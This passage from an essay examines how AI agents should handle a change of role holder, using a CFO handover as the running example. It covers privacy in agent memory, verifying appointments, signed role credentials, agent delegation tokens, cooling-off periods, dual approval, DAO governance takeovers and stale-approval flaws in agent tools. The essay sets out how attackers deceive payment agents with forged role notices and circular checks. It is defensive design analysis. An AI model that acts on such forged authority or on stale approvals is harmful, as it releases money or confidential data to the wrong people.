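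A company's "cfo@" mailbox is a similar identifier. If Dana used it to open a personal airline account, Lee will now receive the password resets for that account. Unlike a stranger who buys a dead company's domain, Lee is entitled to the mailbox, but not to Dana's airline account. The company should ask Dana to move such accounts to another address before she leaves.

### Mailboxes of people who have left

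European regulators have long dealt with this kind of leak without AI, now mostly under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A leaver's mailbox kept open for business messages usually also contains private messages and ones sent in confidence. In an Italian case reported in Mondaq's *Privacy authority fines an insurance agency for non-compliant management*, an agency kept leavers' accounts active for 120 days and automatically forwarded their email to a manager. The regulator found that the agency broke the law. An AI agent that passed all of Dana's email to Lee would do much the same.

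In May 2026 the Belgian authority fined a technology company about €176,000 over a single mailbox that its user found still active six months after leaving, according to Baker McKenzie's *Belgium* (2026). The authority accepts that an employer can keep a mailbox open for a short transition, typically up to a month. It added that restricting access to a mailbox is not the same as deleting it, and took into account that this one held data about many people who had written to it. Digital Policy Alert's *Belgium* describes the user as an external worker, so an interim CFO from a consulting firm could probably bring a similar complaint.

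Discarding the email unread causes other problems. The complainant in the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Beslissing ten gronde 01/2026* (2026) had sold his shares in a company to its new owner and stopped working with it in 2019. The buyer kept his two email addresses active and, at least five months after he left, set its email system to delete anything sent to them. He found out through a private email from 2021. During mediation, he claimed damages for lost business and for the harm that unanswered emails had done to his reputation. The authority held that keeping the addresses active was itself processing of his personal data, because they contained his name.

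The Belgian Data Protection Authority generally expects an employer to close the mailbox when the person leaves. It allows an automatic reply to run for one month, or three in some circumstances, to tell senders whom to contact instead. Its *Waarschuwing nr. 11/2025* (2025) links the longer period partly to how much responsibility the person had, so three months might suit a CFO. Such a reply fits Nissenbaum's theory well because it lets each sender choose a recipient again. Lee will then get the supplier's emails but not those from Dana's sister.

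### A medical note to the office's own agent

Suppose Dana told the agent in month three that she was having an operation on the 12th, would need strong painkillers for two weeks, and wanted no meetings before ten until further notice. In month five, Lee asks why the calendar still blocks every morning. If the agent answers fully, it will tell Lee about the operation.

The company could fairly argue that the record of the blocked mornings belongs to the office, because the company owns the agent and the record concerned the CFO's calendar. But Dana gave her reason for blocking them only so that the agent could manage her time, which it no longer does. If executives expected their successors to read such reasons, they would tell the agent less, and it would serve them worse. The company would have a better case if it had warned Dana that later CFOs could read the agent's memory, though Nissenbaum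 doubts that notice is enough to make a flow of information appropriate.

The agent should probably remove the block and tell Lee that it was Dana's preference. It can also keep a record of the days the CFO was unavailable, since Lee may need that to understand a late approval. It should not give Lee the medical details. If an auditor asks whether Dana was fit to approve payments in those two weeks, the company can ask Dana herself.

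The agent should also file notes about Dana herself under her name. Filing notes under a fixed identifier for the role helps an agent notice that Lee has replaced Dana, but a note filed that way saying "the CFO is recovering from surgery" would pass to Lee, and the agent might even mistake Lee for the patient.

If the agent revealed the operation, the company would probably be responsible. Lexgo's *The use of work-related chat groups* reports a Belgian decision of January 2026 about private messages shared in a work-related WhatsApp group. The authority held that an employer remains responsible under the GDPR even when an employee does the sharing.

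### A complaint about the new CFO

In month four, a clerk writes to "the CFO" that the head of treasury has been pressing staff to approve invoices without paperwork. Lee is head of treasury at the time. Dana leaves before she can deal with the complaint, and in month five the agent includes it in a list of open matters for the new CFO.

The complaint looks like office content, since the clerk addressed it to the office and it concerns the finance department, but Lee could retaliate against the clerk or destroy evidence. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient and the subject were different people when the clerk wrote, and the appointment has made them the same. The clerk presumably chose the previous CFO because Lee reported to her. The agent should therefore look for the person Lee reports to now, probably the chief executive, or someone on the board if the chief executive is also involved.

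The agent also has to work out that the complaint is about Lee, whom the clerk may not have named. "The head of treasury" in a message from month four means whoever held that post then, even though the agent has to send the complaint to whoever holds the recipient's role now. If the agent looks up the head of treasury in month five, it will find Lee's replacement, see no conflict and deliver the complaint to Lee.

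Lee will eventually have to hear the accusation to respond to it, but whoever investigates should decide when. Until then, Lee may ask the agent whether there are any open complaints. The agent shouldn't lie, but it could say that it does not report on complaints from before a handover and that another office handles them. If it gives every new occupant of the role this answer, Lee won't learn anything about this case from it.

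### A sorting rule and its limits

Before showing Lee anything from Dana's time, an agent could go through these questions in order and stop at the first one that applies:

1. Is it about Lee personally? Send it to whoever Lee reports to, or to someone the company has chosen in advance for such conflicts.
2. Is it something that a new CFO wouldn't need for the job? Keep it from Lee, and let Dana collect it before the company deletes it.
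3. Did someone share it in confidence, or is it the kind of thing people usually share that way, such as news about their health? Give Lee only the practical part, and ask the person it concerns before giving more.
4. Does none of this apply? Give it to Lee.

If the agent can't answer a question, it should hold the item and ask someone other than Lee.

Many messages mix business and private matters, and often only Dana could separate them. CMS Law-Now's *Hungary's data authority issues fines for failure to provide access* (2020) reports a ruling that a company could not be expected to sort a former employee's private emails alone. The regulator ordered the company to sort them with him. Dana may be unwilling to help, for example if she is suing the company.

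The rule also leaves open what Dana can claim, since it determines only what Lee sees. In a case described in Mondaq's *Italian Data Protection Authority, corporate e-mail and former employees’ right of access*, a company gave a former employee only the messages it considered strictly personal, but the regulator decided that work emails were also the account holder's personal data. Dana might therefore be entitled to a copy of a message that the rule correctly gives to Lee.

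An agent's memory is harder to sort than a mailbox because the agent may have combined several messages into one summary. The summary "Keep the analyst off late shifts" contains nothing medical, so Lee receives it under the rule. But if Lee asks why, an agent that still has the analyst's original message might reveal the medical reason.

Holding back too much also causes problems. If a supplier's email begins with good wishes for Dana's recovery and ends with a payment deadline, the agent may hold it until the deadline has passed. It could instead tell Lee the sender and the deadline at once and hold back the rest. For an unpaid bill from a cancer clinic, though, the sender's name alone would reveal what Dana wanted to keep private.

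## Verifying that a role has changed hands

A role-tracking agent has to switch from serving Dana to serving Lee at the right moment, and it often learns of the change from a message. Suppose that in month five the payments agent receives an email saying that Lee has replaced Dana as CFO. The email gives a new address for Lee and includes Lee's approval of an invoice. It may well be genuine, but the agent needs answers to four questions before it pays. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all four.

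| Question | What answers it | What defeats the check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the writer really Lee? | A live meeting with an identity document, or a signature from a key already known to be Lee's | A cloned voice or a stolen login |
| Is Lee the CFO? | The board's own record, or someone who can speak for the board | Forged minutes or an altered directory entry |
| May the CFO approve this payment? | The company's written limits for each role | A title so grand that nobody looks up the limits |
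| Is the request freely Lee's own? | A private conversation with Lee about this payment | A threat, or a lie that Lee believes |

At Fideuram, the chairman who called the head of treasury would have passed the first two checks, but perhaps not the last two.

A person can also keep a role but lose some of its powers. *Provable Authority*, a white paper from ChainIT, which sells checks of this kind, mentions a finance director whose delegated powers have changed since he received them (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026). His login still works and his title is still correct, so an agent that checks only those will keep accepting approvals he is no longer authorized to give.

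Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a trusted directory can provide evidence of who the right recipient is but has no authority to approve a further disclosure. When the agent finds Lee's name under "CFO", it can use the entry to decide where to send the cash report, but not whether Lee may also have the payroll file.

Whether someone acted of their own free will is the hardest question for software to answer. If someone forces Lee to approve a payment, Lee's own key signs it, and the signature looks the same as any other. The agent can notice warning signs, such as a demand for secrecy or a payee the company has never paid before, and ask a colleague to talk to Lee alone. The colleague should discuss the reason for the payment with Lee, because someone who believes a false story will sincerely confirm that he wants the money sent.

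### Calling back, and whom to call

The simplest check is to call the person on a number the company recorded before the message arrived. An attacker who can imitate Lee's voice still fails unless he also controls Lee's phone line or has altered the number on file. The caller should ask about the particular invoice, because Lee will truthfully say yes to "Are you the new CFO?" even if someone else sent the approval from Lee's account. The agent can hold the invoice and ask an employee to make the call.

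Calling back works less well for someone new to the company. If Lee was already head of treasury, the company has had Lee's number for years, but if Lee comes from another firm, the only number may be the one in the email or one that HR entered last week. In that case, the agent needs to ask someone else who knows about the appointment.

Dana can usually confirm that she is leaving, and she will deny it if an impostor has made up the change. But she doesn't choose her successor, so her answer doesn't show that Lee got the post. She may also be ill, dead or angry about her dismissal, and if the check required her consent, she could keep Lee out by not replying.

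The board, or whoever else makes the appointment, can confirm whether Lee now holds the role. The agent should ask a contact that the company chose beforehand, such as the company secretary, for the appointee's name, starting date and permanent account identifier. Two employees may be called Lee, so the agent needs the identifier to check that the account approving the invoice belongs to the one the board appointed. This check will not detect an appointment that the attacker engineered, because the board will truthfully confirm it.

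### Checks that go round in a circle

Many services check a new address by sending a code to it and asking for the code back. This catches typing mistakes, because it shows that whoever gave the address can read mail there, but it doesn't show that the address belongs to Lee. If an attacker sent the email about the new CFO, he can return the code, and the agent will record the address as verified. Meta's support assistant sent account-reset messages to addresses that the requesters supplied, with similar results.

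A check is circular when it relies on information supplied by the person under suspicion. Most people would notice this if they had to verify a suspicious email by calling a number given in it. It is harder to notice when the same information arrives by two routes. If the HR system fills in the directory automatically, a false CFO entered in the HR system will also appear in the directory, and the two records will match.

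A code sent to Dana's existing address would be a better test, since it would at least show that whoever uses that account accepts the change. It would still fail if the attacker controlled the account, as happened in the university payroll thefts. For each check, the company can ask whether the sender of the notice could have chosen the address, number or document it depends on. If so, the check adds almost nothing.

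### Signed credentials for official roles

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs a scheme that lets Lee prove the role to outsiders who have no contact at the company. A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies a company or other organisation, and a verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a digitally signed credential built on it. A person signs with a private key, which he keeps secret, and others can check the signature without it. GLEIF's *vLEI Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Primary Document* (2026) distinguishes people who represent an organisation in official roles from those in functional roles.

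The procedure for official roles is in GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026). For a company with several signatories, it works roughly like this:

1. An issuer approved by GLEIF gives the company its own credential, which the company's authorised representatives use to sign on its behalf.
2. A representative checks Lee's identity in a live session, for example a video meeting without filters or avatars. If a representative already knows Lee well in the role, this check can shrink to confirming the legal name on Lee's identity document.
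3. Lee creates an identifier controlled by a private key. During a live meeting, the representative sends a challenge made for that session, Lee signs it, and the representative checks the signature. This connects the person on the screen to the key.
4. The required number of representatives sign an authorisation for Lee's credential, which includes the role and Lee's identifier, and send it to the issuer.
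5. An employee of the issuer looks for Lee's name and role in an official public source, such as a business registry. If they aren't there, he asks the company for documents such as board minutes or notarised articles.
6. The employee also meets Lee live and asks Lee to confirm the identifier aloud. If it doesn't match the authorisation, the session ends. Otherwise Lee signs another challenge.
7. The employee signs the credential, a second employee approves and signs it, and Lee accepts it. GLEIF then lists it on the company's public page.

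At step 5 the issuer must refuse documents that are neither certified nor notarised, and documents it found only through the company's own links. This prevents one kind of circular verification. The rule matters for Lee because a CFO who isn't a director may not appear in any registry. If the issuer can't confirm the role either way, the company can authorise only a functional-role credential. In a company with a single signatory, that person authorises his own credential, so the issuer is the only outside check.

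When Lee leaves the role, the company's representatives must withdraw the authorisation. The issuer then revokes the credential within a time set by its service agreement, and GLEIF deletes the entry from the public page. This process depends on the company starting it. A company that forgets to remove Dana from its directory could forget this too, and she would still have valid proof of an office she has left.

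A valid credential is good evidence that this is Lee and that Lee holds the office. It doesn't include a payment limit, though the company could attach further facts in a linked credential. GLEIF warns that a valid credential doesn't mean the company is honest or safe to do business with. GLEIF also holds the company liable if its officials misuse their credentials.

GLEIF lists five revisions of these rules between August 2023 and March 2026. The ban on filters and avatars dates from April 2024. The revisions show that GLEIF maintains the scheme, but they don't show how many companies use it. Before a company makes its agent require such credentials, it should check whether its bank and suppliers have them. Otherwise the agent may turn away people who have no practical way to comply.

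### Extending the chain to an agent

A supplier may get an order from Lee's AI agent instead of from Lee. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the supplier check three linked records, which they call tokens:

- A user token identifies the person. It is the same kind that many websites already use for logins.
- An agent token identifies the agent and can list its limitations.
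- A delegation token, signed by the user, refers to the other two. It defines what the agent may do for that user, and when the permission expires or where to check whether someone has revoked it.

If Lee also had an official-role credential, the supplier could in principle trace the order from the agent to Lee and from Lee to the company. Without one, the tokens might show that Lee authorised the agent but not that Lee is CFO.

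South and colleagues suggest that a model translate plain-English instructions on the agent's limits into fixed rules, which the user then reviews and ordinary software enforces. They do not want the limits to depend on the instructions alone, because a model may misread them or an attacker may bypass them.

The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for giving one service access to another. OAuth lets that access continue while the user is away, which suits an agent that works overnight. But the agent's access can also outlast Dana's job unless the token expires or someone revokes it. The scheme is occupant-tracking because each delegation comes from a particular person. If Dana signed the agent's delegation token, Lee has to sign a new one, even though the agent's job hasn't changed. Signing again is a nuisance, but it makes someone deal with the handover.

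Revoking Dana's delegation could stop an agent that other people also use. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, VERA, that keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent grant of authority remains valid. If Dana and the treasurer had each authorised the agent, it could keep running under the treasurer's grant after Dana's was revoked.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In February, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that people often share their own logins with agents or give them long-lived access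 keys, and that anyone who obtains these credentials can use them. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, tied to the user or system operating it.

On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles, after the February paper drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require that people can trace an agent to whoever launched it, that its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and that it can't alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It hasn't yet published its practice guide. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists a draft project description as future work.

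Companies can already use parts of this. Zhou and Zhang note that the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, has a standard for logins and broad permissions. Finer limits, such as permission for a single operation, come from the research systems they survey.

### Why credentials move the attack to the issuer

An attacker who can't forge a signature will try to get a genuine one. To get a false vLEI for the CFO's role, he could deceive the company's representatives into authorising the wrong person, then convince two employees of the issuer. If he had already added a false director to the public register, the issuer might take that entry as confirmation. This is more work than deceiving one HR clerk, but the result is more valuable, because outsiders will trust the credential without calling the company.

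A corrupt issuer could do more damage, because it also issues the companies' own credentials. It could give a credential in a company's name to an impostor, who could then authorise a false CFO. GLEIF monitors issuers' logs for unreported role credentials, but a dishonest issuer could report a false credential as if it were normal.

GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) lets GLEIF terminate an issuer, for instance if the issuer's own LEI lapses. The issuer can then neither issue nor revoke credentials. Its existing credentials don't all become invalid at once, because companies get 90 days to move to another issuer. This protects honest companies from a sudden interruption but may keep a false credential usable for longer. If Lee leaves during those 90 days, the old issuer can't revoke Lee's credential, so a careful supplier should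 also check whether the company has withdrawn its authorisation.

### How much a suspicious notice proves

Suppose a company's software screens the notices of role changes it receives from suppliers and customers, and 1 in 100 is false. The screen flags 90% of the false notices and 5% of the genuine ones. For 10,000 notices, that gives:

| | False | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
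| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged notices, about 15%, are false. The screen is fairly accurate, but there are so many genuine notices that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of false notices it catches. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common false notices are. With the same screen, the share of flagged notices that are false would be under 2% if 1 in 1,000 notices were false, and two-thirds if 1 in 10 were.

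If the agent refused every flagged notice, it would reject five or six genuine changes for each false one it stopped. Each wrong refusal could also cause a stale-occupant leak. A flag should therefore lead to a check of the notice. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a human. Blackburn and colleagues list several responses between accepting and rejecting a request, including checking it further, sending it for review and putting it on hold.

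Suppose employees call back about all 585 flagged notices, and 90% of the false notices fail this check, along with 2% of the genuine ones. Then 81 false notices and about 10 genuine ones fail, so about 89% of the failures are false. When a notice fails, the agent then has good reason to refuse the change and report it. But if the attackers supplied the phone numbers, the calls would expose almost none of the false notices.

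The screen also misses 10 false notices. They are only about 1 in 940 of the unflagged notices, but one of them could concern someone whose approval releases payments. A company changes its own CFO so rarely that it can check every notice of such a change, flagged or not.

For less powerful roles, too many checks can make each check less reliable. NIST warns that people who get constant approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. The agent could first compare account identifiers with ones the supplier confirmed earlier, and only ask an employee to call if they don't match.

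## Cooling-off periods and dual approval

An attacker may get a false CFO past every check on identity and appointment. The company can still prevent a theft if the agent waits before obeying the new CFO and someone discovers the mistake in the meantime. The signature rule at the Singapore healthcare firm helped in this way, more or less by accident. A cooling-off period creates the delay on purpose by making the agent wait a fixed time after a new occupant of the role is recorded before acting on the change. A company can also require dual approval, which means two people must approve the change before it takes effect.

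### Five states of a handover

With both safeguards in place, a role transition can pass through five states:

| State | What has happened | Who gets the cash report | Who can approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | An administrator has entered Lee as the next CFO | Dana | Dana |
| Notified | The company has told Dana, the company secretary and the treasurer, using contact details it already held | Dana | Dana |
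| Waiting | Two people have approved the change, and the cooling-off period is running | Dana if she is still CFO, otherwise nobody | Dana if she is still CFO, otherwise two officers named in advance, acting together |
| Active | The wait has ended without an objection | Lee | Lee |
| Reversed | The board has confirmed that it never appointed Lee | Dana, if she never left | Dana, if she never left |

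The first two rows assume Dana is still in the job. If she has left, the agent should treat the role as it does in the waiting state, starting from the moment she left.

During the wait, the agent could serve Dana, Lee, both or neither. Serving Lee makes the wait pointless. Serving Dana suits a planned handover in which she stays until Lee starts, because a false change then gains the attacker nothing. But if she has already left, the agent leaks the report to her and keeps paying what she approves until the wait ends.

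Sending the report to both Dana and Lee is a poor choice, since at least one of them has no right to it. If either can approve a payment alone, an attacker posing as Lee can take the money immediately. Requiring both approvals prevents an impostor or a former CFO from paying anyone alone, but every payment stalls if Dana is ill or angry enough to refuse approval.

If the agent serves neither CFO while a change is pending, the money and the figures stay safe, but an attacker can halt the company's payments just by proposing a false CFO. The table therefore assigns urgent payments to two other officers, who must have held that power before anyone proposed the change. Otherwise an attacker could propose a false CFO to bring in a stand-in he controls.

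A company can often avoid delays by recording appointments early. If the board decides in April that Lee will take over on 1 June, an administrator can record the change in May, and the cooling-off period will end before Lee starts.

### How long to wait

A longer wait gives people more time to catch a false change, but it also delays every genuine one. Suppose false changes occur *a* times a year, and each causes a loss of *V* if nobody stops it. Genuine changes occur *r* times a year, and each day of delay causes a loss of *k*. People notice a false change at a rate of *λ* a day, so the chance that nobody has noticed it after *w* days is e^(−λw). For example, if λ is 1, 37% of false changes are unnoticed after one day and 14% after two.

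The expected cost per year is then:

aV·e^(−λw) + r·k·w

The first part is the loss from false changes that outlast the wait, and the second is the cost of delaying genuine ones. Lengthening the wait reduces the first part by λaV·e^(−λw) per day and increases the second by rk per day. The total is lowest when these two rates are equal, which gives:

w = ln(aVλ/(rk))/λ

Suppose a company faces one false change every fifty years (a = 0.02), which would cost it $1 million. It also has one genuine change every five years (r = 0.2), and each day's delay costs $1,000. With no wait, it would lose an average of $20,000 a year.

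| Rate of noticing (λ) | Average time until someone notices | Best wait | Yearly cost with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 4.6 days | About $1,120 |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 23 days | About $6,600 |
| 0.01 or lower | 100 days or more | No wait | $20,000 |

As people become slower to notice, the best waiting period grows to about 37 days, then shrinks because waiting prevents too few losses to justify the delay. At a λ of 0.01, the company does best not to wait at all.

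These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the frequency of false changes precisely. Because the formula uses a logarithm, large errors in most of the figures matter little. If a false change cost $10 million instead of $1 million, the best wait with a λ of 1 would rise by only 2.3 days. An error in λ matters much more. If the company chose 4.6 days because it expected someone to notice within a day or so, but people took ten days on average, its yearly cost would be about $13,500. The company should therefore focus on making sure that someone is told of the change and looks at it.

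The formula assumes that people are equally likely to notice on any day, but most people read a message soon after it arrives or not at all. An attacker can also propose a change just before a long holiday. The company can deal with both problems by starting the cooling-off period only after someone it notified confirms that they have read the notice and recognise the change. If nobody answers, the change doesn't take effect.

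For an engineered appointment, λ is close to zero, because the board really did appoint Lee.

### What happens when nobody looks

Some of the best-documented failures of waiting periods come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared funds on a blockchain by voting. Anyone can buy the tokens that carry the votes, so an attacker can buy enough to vote himself control of the money. The other members have until the end of the vote to stop him.

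An attacker twice tried to take over a DAO called Build Finance in February 2022. According to The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022), the first proposal failed after a moderator spotted it and urged members to vote against it. *Who Controls a DAO?*, a blog post about the theft, adds that only one member's vote opposed that proposal. The attacker then moved his tokens to another account and tried again. The automatic alert didn't work, nobody seems to have noticed the second proposal, and it passed. Members had the same 24-hour voting period both times, so the missing alert probably explains why the second proposal passed.

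A longer voting period didn't protect Synthetify, another DAO. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a study of 28 incidents at DAOs, describes how an attacker made more than 20 meaningless proposals there over two months to see whether anyone was watching. Each vote lasted seven days, and only the attacker took part. The attacker then proposed a change with hidden code that let him withdraw the funds, and it passed unopposed in October 2023.

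People who notice an attack also need the power to stop it. In November 2023 someone bought enough tokens in Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned DAO, to propose taking control of its remaining assets. One of the founders raised the alarm, and members narrowly voted the proposal down. Six days later a second attacker appeared, with too many tokens for the members to outvote. Their only remaining defence was a proposal of their own that would have made the assets permanently inaccessible to everyone. The attacker eventually withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome partly to luck. In a company, λ should therefore include only discoveries by people who can halt the change or quickly reach someone who can.

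### Beanstalk: a wait that did not apply to the voters

Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, had an emergency procedure that required a 24-hour wait and two-thirds of the votes to approve a change. On 17 April 2022, an attacker met both conditions and drained its funds.

The attacker had made a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine. The developers later said they had found it "very strange" but had not realised an attack was under way, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Once the 24 hours were up, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion with a flash loan, which needs no collateral because it is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. He used the money to gain a large majority of the votes, passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan. In *Beanstalk Governance Exploit*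 (2022), the developers, Beanstalk Farms, put the theft at about $77 million of users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own currency. Feichtinger and colleagues put the total damage at about $182 million.

The members had a day to examine the proposal, but no time to find out who would be voting on it. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that newly acquired tokens gave their owner voting power immediately. Many DAOs prevent this by recording everyone's voting power some time after a proposal appears and before voting begins, because a flash loan can't last that long.

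A company has the same weakness if someone who becomes an approver in the morning can approve a new CFO in the afternoon. It should accept approvals only from people who were already approvers when the change was proposed, and it should apply the cooling-off period to new approvers as well as new CFOs.

### Waits for domain names and bank accounts

ICANN, which sets the rules for internet domain names, has reviewed a much longer cooling-off period. When someone changes the name, organisation or email address recorded for a domain's owner, the registrar (the company that manages the registration) must normally block transfers to another registrar for 60 days. The block is meant to stop a hijacker who has just changed these details from moving the domain to a registrar where it would be harder to recover.

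ICANN's *Final Report on the Transfer Policy Review Policy Development Process* (2025) found it "not clear" that the lock reduces hijacking. The working group had little evidence because registrars deal with most hijackings themselves and did not supply figures when asked. It also found that registrars often waived the lock on their customers' behalf, sometimes without the customers realising, which left the lock with little or no security value. The lock also hindered honest owners, for instance when one company bought another and wanted to move its domains.

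The group recommended abolishing this lock. Registrars would instead tell the owner about a change within 24 hours, with instructions for reversing it. If the email address had changed, the notice would have to go to the old one. The group also recommended a 30-day lock after a domain moves to a new registrar, to allow time to undo a fraudulent move.

It also wanted to drop a form of dual approval in which the old and new owners both confirm a change, partly because a hijacker who controls the owner's mailbox can give the confirmation himself. But the hijacker could also delete the new notice, which goes to the same mailbox. Registrars may send a text message too, but they don't have to, and they may let owners opt out of notices altogether. ICANN's board has adopted the recommendations, according to OpenSRS's *ICANN86 Policy Recap*, a domain company's account of a June 2026 meeting. ICANN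 still has to turn them into policy, so there are no results yet.

Banks use shorter waits. Customers in Singapore approve payments with a digital token set up on their phone. In January 2022, after a series of phishing thefts, the country's financial regulator and banks announced that a new token would stay inactive for at least 12 hours. Banks would also warn customers at their existing number or email address when someone asked to change it. A thief who sets up a victim's token on his own phone then has to wait, which gives the victim a chance to see a warning. The banks introduced several other measures at the same time, so it would be hard to tell how much the wait achieved.

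### How much a second approver adds

Dual approval can force an attacker to deceive at least two people instead of one, but it gives less protection if the same lie works on both.

Suppose each approver wrongly accepts a false change 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. Now suppose that in 2% of cases the same evidence, such as convincing forged minutes, fools both approvers. In the other 98%, each still makes independent mistakes 5% of the time. Both then accept the false change in 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 2.2% of cases, about nine times as often.

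| Number of approvers | All fooled, if mistakes are independent | All fooled, if one cause fools everyone in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

When approvers can fail for a shared reason, a second approver still helps, but a third adds almost nothing. Halving the chance of that shared failure to 1% would help far more than a third approver, lowering the failure rate for two approvers to about 1.2%.

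In practice, the same cause often misleads several approvers. At Fideuram, the same group of fraudsters deceived both the chairman and the head of treasury. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two cases in which one cause misled many voters. For almost four months in 2021, a bug in Tally, a popular voting website for DAOs, recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour. There is no evidence that it changed a result, but voters could not easily see the error, and adding more voters who used the site would not have corrected it. In 2023 an attacker at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, copied a proposal that members had already approved and added a feature that let him replace its code afterwards. The members approved it because it looked like the earlier one.

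A company can reduce the chance that the same false information misleads both approvers by giving them different sources. One could ask the company secretary what the board decided, while the other meets Lee in person. If both only check the same email and directory entry, the second approval adds little protection.

### A second administrator for dangerous commands

An attack on the medical technology company Stryker on 11 March 2026 brought new attention to dual approval in device management. Companies use software such as Microsoft Intune to control employees' computers and phones remotely, including to erase lost or stolen devices. The attackers appear to have used this legitimate function to erase devices around the world at the same time, according to *Stryker taken down by Iran linked wiper attack* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The attack disrupted Stryker's orders, manufacturing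 and shipping, according to VPNCentral's *CISA urges companies to lock down Microsoft Intune after Stryker cyberattack*, which cites Reuters.

A week later CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged companies to turn on Multi Admin Approval, an Intune option that requires a second administrator's account to approve sensitive actions before they take effect. CISA's examples include wiping devices, running scripts and changing administrators' roles. The law firm Alston & Bird believes this directly addresses some of the activity in the Stryker attack.

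Including role changes in the list is important because otherwise an attacker with one stolen administrator account could create a second and approve his own request. The rule requires two accounts but not necessarily two people, so it gives no protection if an attacker has stolen two accounts or if one employee uses both. Appointments to roles that can release payments should have at least the protection CISA recommends for erasing a laptop.

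### Deaths, tired approvers and dismissed executives

One objection is that a company can't always wait. If Dana dies on a Thursday and salaries are due on Friday, a five-day pause would delay everyone's pay. The formula also gives every day of delay the same weight, although missing a payday does far more harm than going without a CFO on a day when nothing is due.

Two officers named in advance can handle most of this, and the company can let regular payments to known recipients continue at their usual amounts. It should be much more careful about a procedure that lets a new CFO skip the wait, because an attacker will invent an emergency to use it. Beanstalk's attacker used its emergency procedure. An emergency power is safer if it can only stop things. At MakerDAO, another DAO, for example, token holders can shut the system down and recover a share of its funds. Misusing such a power can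 still cause disruption but can't send money to an attacker.

Another objection is that people who have to approve things all day stop reading them. Synthetify's attacker relied on inattention, and ICANN's working group noted that many domain owners would rather not receive notices of changes. This is a good argument against requiring two approvals for every invoice, but a much weaker one against requiring them for appointing a new CFO, which happens once in five years in the example. The company can also limit how many changes one person may propose at a time, as many DAOs do, so that an attacker can't hide a false one among dozens.

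The most serious objection is that a wait designed to keep out a false CFO could also let a hostile real one keep her authority after she is dismissed. If the company dismisses Dana and the agent waits 4.6 days before acting on the change, she can approve payments to herself in the meantime. Muneeb Akhter needed only about an hour at Opexus.

The company can avoid this by treating removal and appointment as separate changes. The agent should stop accepting Dana's approvals as soon as someone with the authority to suspend her reports the dismissal, and start accepting Lee's only after the wait. Acting on a false report would lose the company a few days of Dana's work, at $1,000 a day in the example, while ignoring a true one could lose it $1 million.

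Dana might also object to Lee's appointment when she is notified of it, just to keep Lee out. Her objection should delay the change only until the company secretary has confirmed what the board decided. Feichtinger and colleagues see a similar danger in DAOs that let a guardian cancel proposals, since the guardian can end up deciding which proposals pass.

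## Checking the role again at the moment of action

A waiting period controls when Lee's authority begins, but an agent can also act on authority that has already ended. Suppose Dana approves a $40,000 invoice on Friday afternoon, and the payments agent schedules the transfer for Monday. Lee takes over on Sunday, and the directory is correct by that evening. The transfer still goes out on Monday morning on Dana's approval, because the agent checked Dana's authority only on Friday.

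Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The agent's Friday lookup was accurate, but the agent didn't check again before acting. This differs from outdated memory, since the error can occur even when the agent remembers everything correctly.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on changed. For example, a user could approve a script, and the agent would still run it after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, but the agent did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command in a different directory. The vendors have fixed all 17. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw alone, so the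 collection doesn't show how common such errors are across the industry.

Santos-Grueiro found the same gap in recent versions of LangChain and OpenHands, two general-purpose tools for building agents. Neither rereads an approval when it carries out the approved action.

### One complete approval for one exact action

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. To commit an action is to make its effect lasting, for example by sending the payment. At that moment, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact action. A justification can have up to five parts:

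| Part | What the software asks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Does an approval of this action still stand? | Dana approved the invoice and nobody has withdrawn the approval |
| Premises | Are the facts behind the approval still true? | The invoice is unchanged, and the person who approved it is still CFO |
| Dependencies | Has everything that must come first happened? | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
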